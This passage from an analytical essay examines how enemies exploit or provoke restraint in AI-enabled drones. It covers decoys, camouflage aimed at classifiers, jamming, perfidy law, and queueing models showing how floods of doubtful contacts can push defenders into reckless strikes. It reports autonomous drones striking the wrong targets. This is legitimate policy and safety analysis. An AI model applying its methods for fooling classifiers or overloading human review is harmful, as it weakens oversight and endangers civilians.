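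Software does more in long-range strikes on supply vehicles such as the striped trucks. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* saw AI selecting and recognising targets in practically every such strike that Ukrainian drone units had publicised. At that distance, an operator may be unable to react in the last fractions of a second. The article's experts still expected operators to remain necessary. For example, an operator can guide the drone to the right area, where it can search by itself if the link fails.

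A few reports describe weapons that attack without any human decision. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, claimed that ten quadcopters with no link to an operator hit two or so Russian soldiers and a truck near Bakhmut about two years earlier. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026, treats his statements as the only evidence of soldiers killed in this way. He said the drones killed everything they saw. An enemy cannot trigger abstention in a weapon like that because it never abstains, though it may overlook a target. Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets.

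Russia seems to allow its machines more autonomy. The Institute for the Study of War described reports in 2025 of small Russian swarms that chose targets without an operator's approval. A New York Times extract posted on the aggregator Drudge Retort attributes three Ukrainian deaths on 6 July to a fully autonomous Russian drone whose software could not tell a fuel tank from the front of a building. If the extract is accurate, the drone attacked when it should have held back. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reports that Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute said Russia was using AI-equipped drones against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, but that automatic target recognition still produced many errors.

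Other observers give automation a smaller role. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine*, from summer 2026, says every drone still needs at least one operator because the drones use only elements of machine vision. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a former Ukrainian adviser, also judged that autonomy had not yet fulfilled its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*. Meduza's claim is hard to reconcile with the reports of Russian drones choosing their own targets, unless those drones were rare or experimental. People probably still choose most targets, while software increasingly finds them.

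Induced doubt can still hold back a weapon that needs human approval. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that human control is largely an illusion, because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. If he is right, an operator may also defer when the software doesn't flag a truck, and let it go.

Little is known about how these weapons behave when their confidence is low. RFE/RL's account of the Hornet, for example, mentions no confidence threshold. If the Hornet's software shows the operator every possible vehicle, lower confidence might change only the order or colour of the boxes on a screen.

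### Decoys that draw fire

Russia's best-known programme for creating doubt in the air leads air defences to fire rather than abstain. Engineers devised it in late 2022 under the name Operation False Target, according to an anonymous source in Associated Press' *Operation False Target*. A factory at Alabuga, east of Moscow, builds unarmed drones that fly among armed Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia first bought from Iran and now makes itself. Some of the decoys hold only rags or foam. A reflector called a Luneburg lens makes a small foam or wooden drone look as large on radar as an armed one.

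The source told the Associated Press that the decoys should create "a feeling of complete uncertainty". They do create uncertainty, but Ukrainian crews respond by engaging everything they can. Yurii Ihnat, an air force spokesman, said a drone appears on radar only as a point with a speed, direction and altitude. Crews cannot identify it in flight, so they have to jam it or shoot it down.

Chow's rule explains why. The same source put production at about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day, so suppose that one incoming drone in five is armed. An interceptor drone costs about $2,500. If it always hits, using it is worthwhile whenever an armed drone would otherwise do more than $12,500 of damage, because 0.2 × 12,500 = 2,500. For a missile that costs $1 million, the figure is $5 million. The damage from an attack on a power station could exceed either amount, even without counting the lives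 at risk. When a missed drone could do this much damage, firing is worthwhile even if the defender strongly doubts that the drone is armed.

Decoys use up ammunition and attention before more powerful missiles arrive, and at least one type carries a camera that reveals where the air defences are. The Kyiv region spent 20 hours under air alert during the first weekend of November 2024. But the defences did not collapse. An Associated Press analysis found that fewer than 6 per cent of the drones launched since late July of that year had hit a discernible target.

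Ukraine builds long-range decoys too. A Ukrainian company makes one called the Spectr to exhaust Russian air defences, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs. Litnarovych reports in *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* that mock Starlink satellite terminals on the ground draw fire away from real ones.

To make an air defence system hold fire, a drone would need to resemble something the defenders are afraid to shoot, such as one of their own aircraft. That disguise could become more useful as air defence is automated. Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* reports that Ukrainian gun turrets with computer vision have made their first interceptions. In one case, a turret brought down a Geran, the Russian-made version of the Shahed, with about 50 rounds. When an interception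 takes so few rounds, an ordinary decoy wastes little of the defenders' ammunition, and a disguise that stops the turret from firing would be worth more to an attacker.

### Decoys that make the enemy hesitate

Some Shahed drones carry dummy air-to-air missiles. Several have been confirmed from recovered wreckage since the first sightings in December 2025, according to Dagens, a news site relaying a Polish report. The dummies imitate the R-60, a heat-seeking missile that could threaten an aircraft hunting the drone. Some Russian drones can reportedly carry real R-60s, so a pilot cannot safely assume that a missile is fake.

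Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, thinks Russia wants to intimidate the air force and attract attention. These aims conflict, because a frightened pilot may stay away, but a drone that looks more dangerous may draw more interceptors. Dagens mentions only the possibility that a human pilot would hesitate.

Viktor Talanov makes inflatable copies of rocket launchers and other military equipment. Russian footage shows a drone striking one of his launchers as if it were real. Talanov claims that a decoy is also useful when the enemy suspects it is fake, because doubt slows decisions, especially if crews keep moving the decoys as they would real weapons. This is very close to induced abstention, except that the one hesitating is a human operator. However, Talanov is describing his own product, and Litnarovych's article gives no measured delays to support his claim.

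Two US air defence officers, Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, similarly argue for the Modern War Institute at West Point that dummy Patriot batteries delay the Russians, giving real batteries time to fire or move even when the dummies are later recognised. Ukrainian crews build the dummies from painted wood, metal and broken equipment. Russian reconnaissance drones often send low-resolution video, so a rough copy can pass for a real battery. People stay nearby, move the parts around and tend to them after a strike.

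Russia claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October. If Russia meant ten whole batteries, at least three of the claims were false. Decoys may explain some of the false claims, but so may exaggeration. The figures are also better evidence of strikes on the wrong target than of hesitation.

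Hesitation can give a target time to escape. Suppose a real battery stands among four dummies, and analysts check the five in random order, taking 10 minutes over each. On average they identify the real one after 30 minutes, compared with 10 if there were no dummies. If the battery needs 15 minutes to leave, it would never escape without the dummies. With them it escapes four times out of five, because the analysts catch it only if they check it first.

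An enemy that struck all five without checking would save time, but it would use five weapons instead of one. The same dummy can therefore cause either hesitation or wasted fire, depending on whether the enemy is shorter of time or munitions. An army with a few expensive missiles has good reason to check before firing, while one with thousands of cheap drones may prefer to strike anything that looks plausible. Mass-produced first-person-view drones now cost about $400 each, without some sensors and the explosive, according to a Ukrainian commander cited in War on the Rocks. Such low prices make hesitation harder to cause, and this would also apply to a machine if its designers set its threshold for striking by cost.

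### Jamming and false navigation signals

Electronic warfare can stop a drone without making it uncertain about what it sees. Jamming cuts its radio link or drowns out satellite navigation signals, and spoofing replaces those signals with false ones. Spoofing could cause abstention if the drone detected that its position readings were implausible and responded by landing, circling or flying home. Meduza reports that designers fit long-range drones with systems to counter spoofing, but does not describe a drone that turned back because of spoofing. A drone that follows a false signal off course has made an error rather than abstained, though the defender may benefit just as much.

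Military designers have tried to keep a lost operator link from ending an attack. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Ukraine developed machine-vision drones partly because jamming kept its drones from reaching their targets. If the operator's signal disappears, a machine-vision drone can continue towards a target by itself. The experts in UNN's September article describe the same fallback for long-range weapons.

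In this design, interference leads to more automation instead of a pause. An enemy who jams the link removes the person who might have recognised a disguised truck, leaving only the classifier. Stripes and jamming could therefore work better together than separately. This is an inference from how the systems work, and neither source describes anyone combining them. The result would also depend on what the drone does if it recognises no target. One of UNN's experts warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone might make an error that endangered civilians or its own side, which is a reason to make it give up when unsure.

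### A proposal to deceive classifiers

The War on the Rocks article proposes deceiving the whole automated chain of sensors, classifiers and decisions, as well as enemy commanders. Its author worked in a command post at Pokrovsk during the fighting there and later founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. He calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

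His own experience was of deceiving people. In January 2025, knowing that Russian forces were listening, he made a fake radio call pretending to be inside a trench. The Ukrainians did not know who held it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to search the trench, apparently with a prisoner. The case has all three steps, since the call was meant to mislead, the enemy changed its behaviour, and the Ukrainians learned who held the position. But the call prompted Russian soldiers to act rather than making a machine hold back.

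Against a classifier, he writes, a decoy may create a false picture, or at least use up analysts' attention or the classifier's capacity before the system rejects it. The second effect resembles the overload of human operators that queueing theory predicts. He calls both hypotheses, because outsiders cannot observe what military classifiers decide. Like Humphreys, he expects any new signature to work only briefly, until the enemy retrains its system on confirmed examples.

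The proposal also has to make economic sense. High-end inflatable copies of armoured vehicles can cost $10,000 to $100,000, and he argues that a decoy meant to use up $400 drones should cost a fraction of what each drone does. Cheap electronic emitters might achieve this, but he found no documented use of any at that price. A more expensive decoy can still be worthwhile if it opens a route for troops or protects something valuable, such as when a $20,000 decoy attracts one $400 drone but saves a launcher worth millions.

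He considers saturation less powerful than a consistent false story that leads the enemy to a particular decision. His example is Operation Vivaldi, in which Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook the settlement of Nove in September 2026. The corps combined fake signatures and feints with strikes on Russian drone teams, information silence, and jamming that its deputy commander said helped suppress around 20,000 drones. The corps' commander called deception a key factor in the success. Because the corps used all these measures together, the result cannot show how much the deception contributed, let alone whether any Russian classifier became uncertain.

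Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking the proposal and makes it hard for anyone who tries it to tell whether it worked. A crew that paints a truck or sets up an emitter cannot see the drone's confidence score, and usually learns only whether an attack followed. If none did, the drone may have abstained, failed to detect the truck, run short of battery or chosen another target. An army could get a better answer by testing its disguises on captured drones, if the software still worked and the enemy had not since retrained it.

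## What does the law say about exploiting restraint and about reducing it?

The law of armed conflict allows an army to paint its trucks so that enemy drones cannot identify them, but not to paint red crosses on them. It also limits how much less cautious the enemy can make its drones in response. Most of the rules date from 1977 or earlier, when deceiving an enemy meant deceiving a person. No court is known to have decided a case where only a machine was deceived, so the hardest questions are still matters of legal argument.

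### The duty to hold back

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains three rules that call for restraint:

- Article 50(1) covers people. If there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one.
- Article 52(3) covers things that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If there is doubt whether one of them is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.
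- Article 57(2)(b) covers attacks already in preparation or under way. The attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

Article 52(3) doesn't quite cover a drone that can't tell a tank from a tractor, because it concerns doubt about how people are using a civilian object, not about what the object is. But Article 57(2)(a) requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. For a drone, that could mean flying closer or sending the picture to an operator.

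None of these articles sets a level of confidence. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about civilians applies only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. On that reading, a classifier score of 0.94 against a threshold of 0.95 does not by itself establish doubt in the legal sense. If an operator plainly sees a tank in the picture, no doubt remains, whatever the score. Likewise, a score of 0.99 does little to remove doubt if the commander knows that the classifier often mistakes buses for troop carriers.

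More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, including Russia, Ukraine and China. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are not. Customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding, applies many of the same rules to all states, but they disagree about how many. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Turkey's delegate said that accepting the word "must" in the group's text did not mean accepting those formulations as settled customary law, according to an automatic UN transcript.

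The US position has moved closer to the Protocol. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual used to deny that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. A July 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The two rules still differ when the evidence is inconclusive. If the information makes it 70 per cent likely that a building is a command post, an American commander could argue that it "indicates" a military objective, while a commander bound by Article 52(3) would find it harder to deny that there was doubt.

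### What US policy requires of the weapon

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is policy, not law, but it deals with abstention more directly than the treaties do. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't, it must either end the engagement (halting) or get further input from the operator before continuing (referral).

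The clause doesn't mention confidence scores. A drone whose confidence score for a target is 80 per cent breaches the clause only if the operator intended a stricter limit. An enemy can still exploit the clause by causing delay, because a drone that spends its permitted ten minutes circling a vehicle it can't confidently identify then has to stop or ask its operator.

The 2012 version of the American directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists enemy jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure in these weapons. The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a weapon damages something its operators did not mean to hit. That definition does not cover a weapon that wrongly holds fire. The policy treats abstention as a remedy and contains much less about enemies who want to trigger it.

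The 2023 directive may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. The revised version had not appeared by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, so the 2023 version was still the public policy. That version also requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) notes. This does not require a person to approve every strike.

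Other US documents point towards fewer referrals. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, in which AI is expected to start actions while people monitor them. According to the doctrine, the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, so the doctrine may describe an ambition more than current practice.

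### What states have agreed at the UN

States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of government experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. A week later, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, listed the main elements in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. They include human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law, and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects. He did not mention a duty to abort when a machine's assessment is uncertain.

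IANS, relaying the Washington Post, says that the United States and Russia forced the removal of a provision in the report that would have required people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. They also removed the words "predictable" and "reliable". Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

The review provision would have made something like referral compulsory for every target an AI picked, not only the doubtful ones. That would have protected civilians from errors the software made with high confidence, but it would also have guaranteed a queue of human reviews that an enemy could overload. Without the provision, each state can decide how many decisions its weapons refer to people. Russia wanted this, and its delegate said that the forms and methods of human control should be left to states. Turkey stated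 for the record that the text does not require constant direct control, and that paragraph 36(d) leaves room for autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorised.

The chair also explained that whether the text covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, not on the purpose its makers intended. The text covers a weapon if people give it a category of target and the weapon chooses the individual objects itself. A drone searching a road for "enemy armour" would therefore be covered, whereas one attacking a particular formation that its operators had identified might not be.

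The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument and to leave its legal status open. For now, the rules on doubt are still those in existing treaties and customary law.

### Ruses and perfidy

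The law gives an enemy a good deal of freedom to create doubt. Article 37(2) of the Protocol allows ruses of war, which are acts that are meant to mislead an adversary or make them act recklessly, and that break no other rule. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.

Three kinds of deception go too far:

- Perfidy, under Article 37(1), means inviting an adversary to believe that the law protects someone or something, with the intention of betraying that belief. The Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary in this way. Pretending to surrender and then opening fire is the usual example.
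- Misuse of protective emblems, under Article 38, is unlawful whether or not anyone gets hurt. It covers the red cross and red crescent, the flag of truce and several other signs.
- Article 51(7) forbids using civilians as human shields, which includes moving them around to protect military targets.

The last rule matters for any weapon that abstains near civilians. A crew can lawfully stop a ground robot by putting cardboard boxes beside a road, provided the boxes aren't booby-trapped, but not by sending families to stand there. If the enemy does use civilians as shields, Article 51(8) still requires the attacker to follow the ordinary rules for protecting them, so the attacker may not respond by switching off the weapon's caution.

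### Three disguises

The zebra stripes on Russian trucks are clearly lawful. They are camouflage, and because the law gives striped trucks no special protection, the paint does not invite anyone to believe the trucks are protected. This holds even if the paint works on software and not on people. A crew would commit perfidy if it disguised a truck as a civilian lorry and used the disguise to get close enough to kill someone, because Article 37 lists feigning civilian status as an example of perfidy.

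A false red cross on an ammunition truck also clearly breaches Article 38 as soon as the crew displays it. The First Geneva Convention, which binds practically every state, restricts the emblem too, so a state cannot avoid the restriction by staying out of the Protocol. A crew that uses the cross only to get past drones has misused the emblem but has not necessarily committed perfidy, since nobody has been killed, injured or captured. It has done both if soldiers then get out of the truck and shoot people who trusted the cross.

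The hard case is a military vehicle that software classifies as an ambulance but any person would recognise as armoured. This may be possible. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers used a projector to alter the light on a stop sign. People could hardly see the change, but an AI system classified the sign as a 30 mph speed limit. Nobody has publicly shown a similar effect with a vehicle and a military drone.

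One can argue that this is a lawful ruse, because perfidy requires an adversary to believe something and a classifier has no beliefs. The vehicle carries no red cross, so no emblem is misused. Armies have long been free to jam and fool each other's sensors, and a court trying a soldier for a war crime should not stretch the definition of perfidy to cover a case its drafters never considered.

The opposing argument is that the rule protects respect for the law. The adversary is the army that built the drone, and it programmed the drone to spare ambulances because the law required it to. An enemy who exploits that programming abuses the army's respect for the law as much as one who paints a cross, and gives the army the same reason to stop sparing ambulances. The Protocol also already protects some signals that only machines receive. An annex lets medical aircraft identify themselves by radar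 transponder, and Article 38 forbids improper use of the signals the Protocol provides for, so a crew that faked a medical transponder code would probably fail if it argued that no person had heard the signal.

The second argument seems to fit the rule's purpose better, and the first its wording. The transponder comparison is limited, because states agreed on that code in advance and no treaty makes a pattern of pixels a medical signal. The case against the crew is much stronger if the drone passes uncertain cases to a person. If an operator sees a blurred shape labelled "ambulance" and holds fire because of the label, the crew has led a person to believe that the vehicle is protected. Even then, it is perfidy only if the crew goes on to kill, injure or capture someone by betraying that belief.

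The crew's intention complicates the question further. A crew may want a pattern that lowers the drone's confidence in "tank", without caring which other label becomes more likely. If that label turns out to be "ambulance", the crew has probably not invited anyone to believe the vehicle is legally protected. A crew that optimised its pattern for the "ambulance" label has a weaker defence, but the two vehicles could look identical, and an investigator would need the records of how each crew designed its paint to tell them apart.

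### Weapons that refuse to strike protected symbols

Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott propose deliberately building some of this restraint into weapons, an idea they call minimally just AI. A person still chooses the target, but the weapon checks for protected symbols, such as the red cross, and for signs of surrender, and breaks off the attack if it detects either. They contrast this with a far more ambitious machine that would make the whole moral judgement itself. Their version can only cancel strikes that a person has already ordered, and it could prevent a missile from hitting a hospital that the crew that launched it had failed to notice.

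The obvious objection is that enemies would misuse the symbols, for example by painting a red cross on a tank so that missiles turn away from it. A reply consistent with Scholz and Galliott's argument is that this is already unlawful, and that a human gunner who sees a red cross is also supposed to hold fire. On this view, the weapon gives the enemy little beyond what they could already gain by deceiving a conscientious soldier.

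That reply works best against an enemy who fears prosecution or bad publicity. It is weaker when a simple symbol detector replaces a gunner, because the detector would not notice a gun barrel under the red cross, as a gunner might. It also depends on the misuse being plainly illegal, which is in dispute when the disguise is visible only to software.

An army could let an operator override the refusal after checking the target. This would deal with the painted tank, but the weapon would be referring the decision to a person instead of refusing outright, and enough false crosses could give operators more targets than they can check. A radio beacon that only registered medical units can transmit would be harder to copy than paint. Real ambulances would have to carry one, and a weapon could not treat a missing beacon as proof that a vehicle was military.

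### Which reductions in caution are lawful?

The rules on doubt restrict attacks, so a drone that has abstained can keep watching. It can follow the vehicle, look from another angle or call a second drone with a different sensor, and each of these may lawfully resolve the doubt. The rules also don't specify how much room a ground robot must leave around a cardboard box, although its owner must still take constant care to spare civilians. A designer can therefore remove a good deal of exploitable caution from how these machines watch and move without changing the threshold for striking.

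The law leaves the most room to reduce restraint in systems that defend against uncrewed missiles, because those missiles carry nobody whose status could be in doubt. Amoroso and colleagues note that purely defensive systems aimed at objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome and the US Phalanx, are not considered problematic, because they protect people by reacting faster than a human could. Directive 3000.09 exempts some supervised defences of this kind from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons.

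A low threshold for firing is safe only if the incoming object is uncrewed. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. A defender could therefore require strong proof that an incoming object is not an aeroplane, but little proof that it is hostile. Debris from an interception over a city can also kill people on the ground.

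For ground targets, ICRC (2026), a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house becomes a military objective only through its use, location or purpose, so under this limit the machine would not have to decide the question in Article 52(3), whether someone is using a house for fighting. It might still be unable to tell whether an object is a tank. States have not adopted the proposal, but an army could follow it voluntarily.

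The law leaves much less room to reduce restraint where people may be the target. The Protocol requires only feasible precautions, so a commander whose operators are overwhelmed may have an excuse for not examining every picture. But that does not excuse the strike, because the doubt remains and the presumption of civilian status still applies. A drone that fires at a possible civilian whenever no operator responds in time would be very hard to defend legally.

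A commander can take the enemy's past tricks into account. If intelligence shows that a particular unit moves ammunition in vehicles with red crosses, that is evidence about that unit's vehicles, but it doesn't justify programming every drone to ignore red crosses, since most of the crosses may be genuine.

Amoroso and colleagues would instead increase human control, because a person can catch errors caused by an attack on the software. They also support a proposal that weapons securely record each engagement, so that an outside body can check whether an operator was really involved. Such records would be useful after a flood of requests. If they showed that an operator had approved 200 strikes in ten minutes, or one every three seconds, an investigator could reasonably doubt that anyone had made a judgement.

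## Where should the threshold sit when an enemy can produce doubt at will?

No fixed threshold works well against an enemy who can produce doubt at will. Chow's rule sets the threshold by weighing the harm of a wrong act against the harm of abstaining, and treats both as constants. But abstaining does more harm when operators are already busy, and the enemy can influence how busy they are. A defender may get answers too late if the threshold stays strict, but will make more mistakes if it is lowered to shorten the queue. The evidence comes from theory, laboratory experiments and some military modelling, with none from a weapon in use.

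### A cost that rises with the queue

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that either answers a question itself or passes it to human experts, who have a queue of limited length. Each waiting question adds a holding cost h at every time step. If the experts finish one question per step with probability μ, clearing a queue of b questions costs on average

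h × b(b + 1) / (2μ).

With h = 1 and μ = 0.5, the total delay penalty is 110 for a queue of 10 and 420 for a queue of 20. Doubling the queue nearly quadruples the penalty because each question waits for all those ahead of it.

An invented example with simpler costs shows what this means for a weapon. A fleet of drones meets N uncertain contacts an hour, and for each one there is a 15 per cent chance that a strike would be a mistake. A wrong strike costs 100, so acting on an uncertain contact costs 15 on average. Referring a contact costs 5 for the first 60 each hour, which is as many as the operators can answer promptly. Each further referral costs 25 because of the delay. If the defender has to treat all uncertain contacts alike, then

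- acting on all of them costs 15N
- referring all of them costs 5N up to 60 contacts, and 300 + 25 × (N − 60) beyond that.

At 120 contacts an hour, referring and acting each result in a loss of 1,800. Referring results in the smaller loss below that rate, and acting does above it.

| Uncertain contacts per hour | Refer all | Act on all | Refer the first 60, act on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 300 | 900 | 300 |
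| 100 | 1,300 | 1,500 | 900 |
| 120 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| 200 | 3,800 | 3,000 | 2,400 |

The enemy can therefore push the defender into recklessness as well as paralysis. If ordinary traffic produces 50 uncertain contacts an hour, the enemy needs to add 70 to reach the crossing point of 120. Beyond that point, a defender who only minimises loss stops asking and strikes, making at least 18 wrong strikes an hour.

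If the operators can handle 100 referrals promptly instead of 60, the crossing point moves to 200. The enemy then needs 150 extra contacts instead of 70. With these costs, the crossing point is always twice the operators' capacity.

The last column of the table is never dearer than the other two, and above 60 contacts it is cheaper than both. It follows the rule that Saketos and colleagues prove optimal, which is to refer an input only if the expected cost of an error exceeds the marginal cost of referral. The marginal cost includes the review itself and all the extra waiting that one more referral causes later. In the example, the defender compares 15 with 5 for the first 60 contacts and 15 with 25 after that. The threshold is the one in Chow's rule, with the marginal cost in place of a fixed one:

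threshold = 1 − (marginal cost of referral) / (cost of a wrong act).

This gives a threshold of 0.95 while the operators have time and 0.75 once they don't. The uncertain contacts in the example have a confidence of 0.85, so the drones refer them to the operators when the threshold is 0.95 and strike them when it is 0.75. If the queue is full, the system in the paper has to accept the machine's answer, however doubtful it is.

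The mixed policy has a lower overall loss, but it starts acting on doubtful contacts at the 61st, long before the crossing point. At 120 contacts an hour it makes 9 wrong strikes, whereas referring everything would lead to none if the operators were always right. The defender also learns less, because in the model that Saketos and colleagues use, the system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. A flood that makes the system act alone would therefore also remove the feedback that could expose its mistakes.

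Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose a similar rule for social media, where Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. They argue that fixed thresholds waste reviewers' time because the numbers of posts and reviewers vary. Their rule sends a post to a reviewer only if the expected loss from not reviewing it exceeds the loss from delay, which the rule estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. They prove that the average loss can grow in proportion to how long posts stay in view if a platform relies entirely on software or entirely on people, but grows only with the square root of that time under their rule. If posts stay in view for 100 periods, the losses are roughly 100 and 10, ignoring constants.

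Their method could backfire in war because reviewers start with the type of post that has the most items waiting, after an adjustment for difficulty. This clears ordinary congestion efficiently, but if an enemy flooded the queue with one kind of tarpaulin, operators would review the tarpaulins first. Neither paper considers an enemy who chooses inputs to clog the queue.

### What are the doubtful contacts?

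In practice, the chance of error depends on what the enemy adds, although the example keeps it fixed at 15 per cent. Suppose ordinary traffic produces 60 uncertain contacts an hour, and 9 of them would be mistakes if struck. The table shows, for three kinds of added object, when it becomes better to act on every uncertain contact than to refer them all.

| What the enemy adds | Cost of striking each one | Acting becomes cheaper above |
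|---|---|---|
| Its own tanks, disguised | 0 | 84 contacts an hour |
| Decoys | 10, for the wasted munition | 100 contacts an hour |
| Civilian vehicles that look doubtful | 100 | Never |

The defender can see that the number of doubtful contacts has risen, but not which row applies. If the extra 60 contacts are disguised tanks, striking all 120 produces 9 wrong strikes. If they are farmers' lorries under tarpaulins that the enemy handed out, the same decision produces 69. A confidence score of 0.85 that was accurate for last month's traffic is a poor guide once the enemy has changed the mix of vehicles.

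A sudden rise in doubt is evidence that the old error rate no longer holds, which weakens the case for acting when the queue is long. A defender needs to check a sample of the new contacts before relying on that rate.

### A limit on wrong strikes

The analysis so far has treated a wrong strike as a penalty that the defender can choose to accept. The law of armed conflict doesn't generally allow that choice when there is real doubt about whether a target is civilian. With 200 uncertain contacts an hour, the mixed policy would lower the total penalty by 1,400 compared with referring every contact, but the defender would not be allowed to use it if a 15 per cent chance of error amounts to real doubt.

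The defender may still let a contact go. If missing an enemy vehicle counts as a loss of 20, and 85 per cent of uncertain contacts are enemy vehicles, the average loss from letting a contact go is 17. That is more than the 15 for striking but less than the 25 for a late referral. Referring 60 contacts and letting the other 140 go gives a total loss of 2,680, only 280 more than the forbidden policy. But it also lets about 119 enemy vehicles past every hour, which is what the enemy hoped for.

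Engineers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology have modelled hard limits of this kind for munitions that search an area on their own. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, looked for the threshold settings that give a munition the best chance of attacking its target while keeping the chance of attacking a false target under a fixed limit. The resulting curve, the Weapon Operating Characteristic, shows the best achievable chance of attacking the target for each limit, so a commander can choose a limit and see how much effectiveness is lost. Kish (2005), in *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, derived similar curves and found that changing the threshold and search rate during a mission worked better than keeping them constant.

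A hard limit doesn't depend on the queue, so a long queue can't make the weapon reckless, but the enemy can still make it more cautious. Kish, Jacques and Pachter, in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, treat false targets as randomly scattered and take their figures from the sensor's specification and intelligence on the enemy's forces. An enemy can change those figures by planting false targets, or by persuading intelligence analysts that it has.

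A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a munition with plenty of warheads attacks each false target with probability q and expects to meet m of them. The chance of at least one wrong attack is

1 − e^(−qm).

To keep the munition's overall chance of attacking any false target at 10 per cent, its chance of attacking each one can be about 1 per cent if 10 are expected, but only about 0.2 per cent if 50 are expected. The threshold has to rise, so the munition also passes over more real targets. If sensor scores follow bell curves and real targets score three standard deviations higher than false ones on average, the share of real targets it attacks falls from 76 to 55 per cent, even if it never fires at a false one.

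### When does the attack pay?

The enemy also incurs a loss when it creates doubt. Let e be its loss for each extra referral, in the same units as the defender's losses, and assume for simplicity that the enemy gains whatever the defender loses. In the first example, ordinary traffic produces 40 uncertain contacts an hour, and the operators have room for 20 more. Each of those 20 adds only 5 to the defender's losses.

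If e is 10, the enemy loses 5 on each of its first 20 attempts to create doubt, or 100 in total. If the defender keeps referring everything, the enemy then gains 15 per attempt and is ahead overall from the 27th. Against the mixed policy, it gains only 5 per attempt and is ahead from the 41st. If the operators could handle 100 referrals promptly, the enemy would not be ahead until the 121st.

If e is below 5, every extra referral benefits the enemy. If e is above the largest loss that one extra contact can cause the defender, no attack is worthwhile. That maximum is 15 for a defender who strikes once the operators are at capacity, 17 for one who lets contacts go, and 25 for one who keeps referring. Between these limits, only a large enough attack is worthwhile, unless the operators are already at capacity. A few doubtful objects on a quiet day may therefore not be worth their cost to the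 enemy.

On these figures, a legal limit can also make the attack more attractive. If e is 16, the enemy has no reason to attack a defender who would strike at 15, but it can gain by attacking one who may only let contacts go or refer them. This is a real drawback of the rule, although the 100 assigned to a wrong strike may be far too low when the strike kills civilians.

One object can cause several referrals. If a tarpaulin costs 50 and ten drones each refer it to an operator, the enemy spends 5 per referral. If the fleet stores the first operator's answer and reuses it, the tarpaulin causes only one referral, at a cost of 50, and the attack is no longer worth the cost.

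In a real battle, the enemy's gain probably differs from the defender's loss. The enemy may only want to get one convoy through. Suppose it spends 2,000 on a flood of doubtful objects, which raises the chance of saving a convoy worth 10,000 from 30 to 60 per cent. The enemy then gains 3,000 on average, more than it spent, even if the referrals cost the defender very little.

### What the theorems leave out

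Researchers have proved a good deal about abstention under attack, but mostly to prevent wrong answers. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that a classifier has to trade ordinary performance for robustness. They define two errors:

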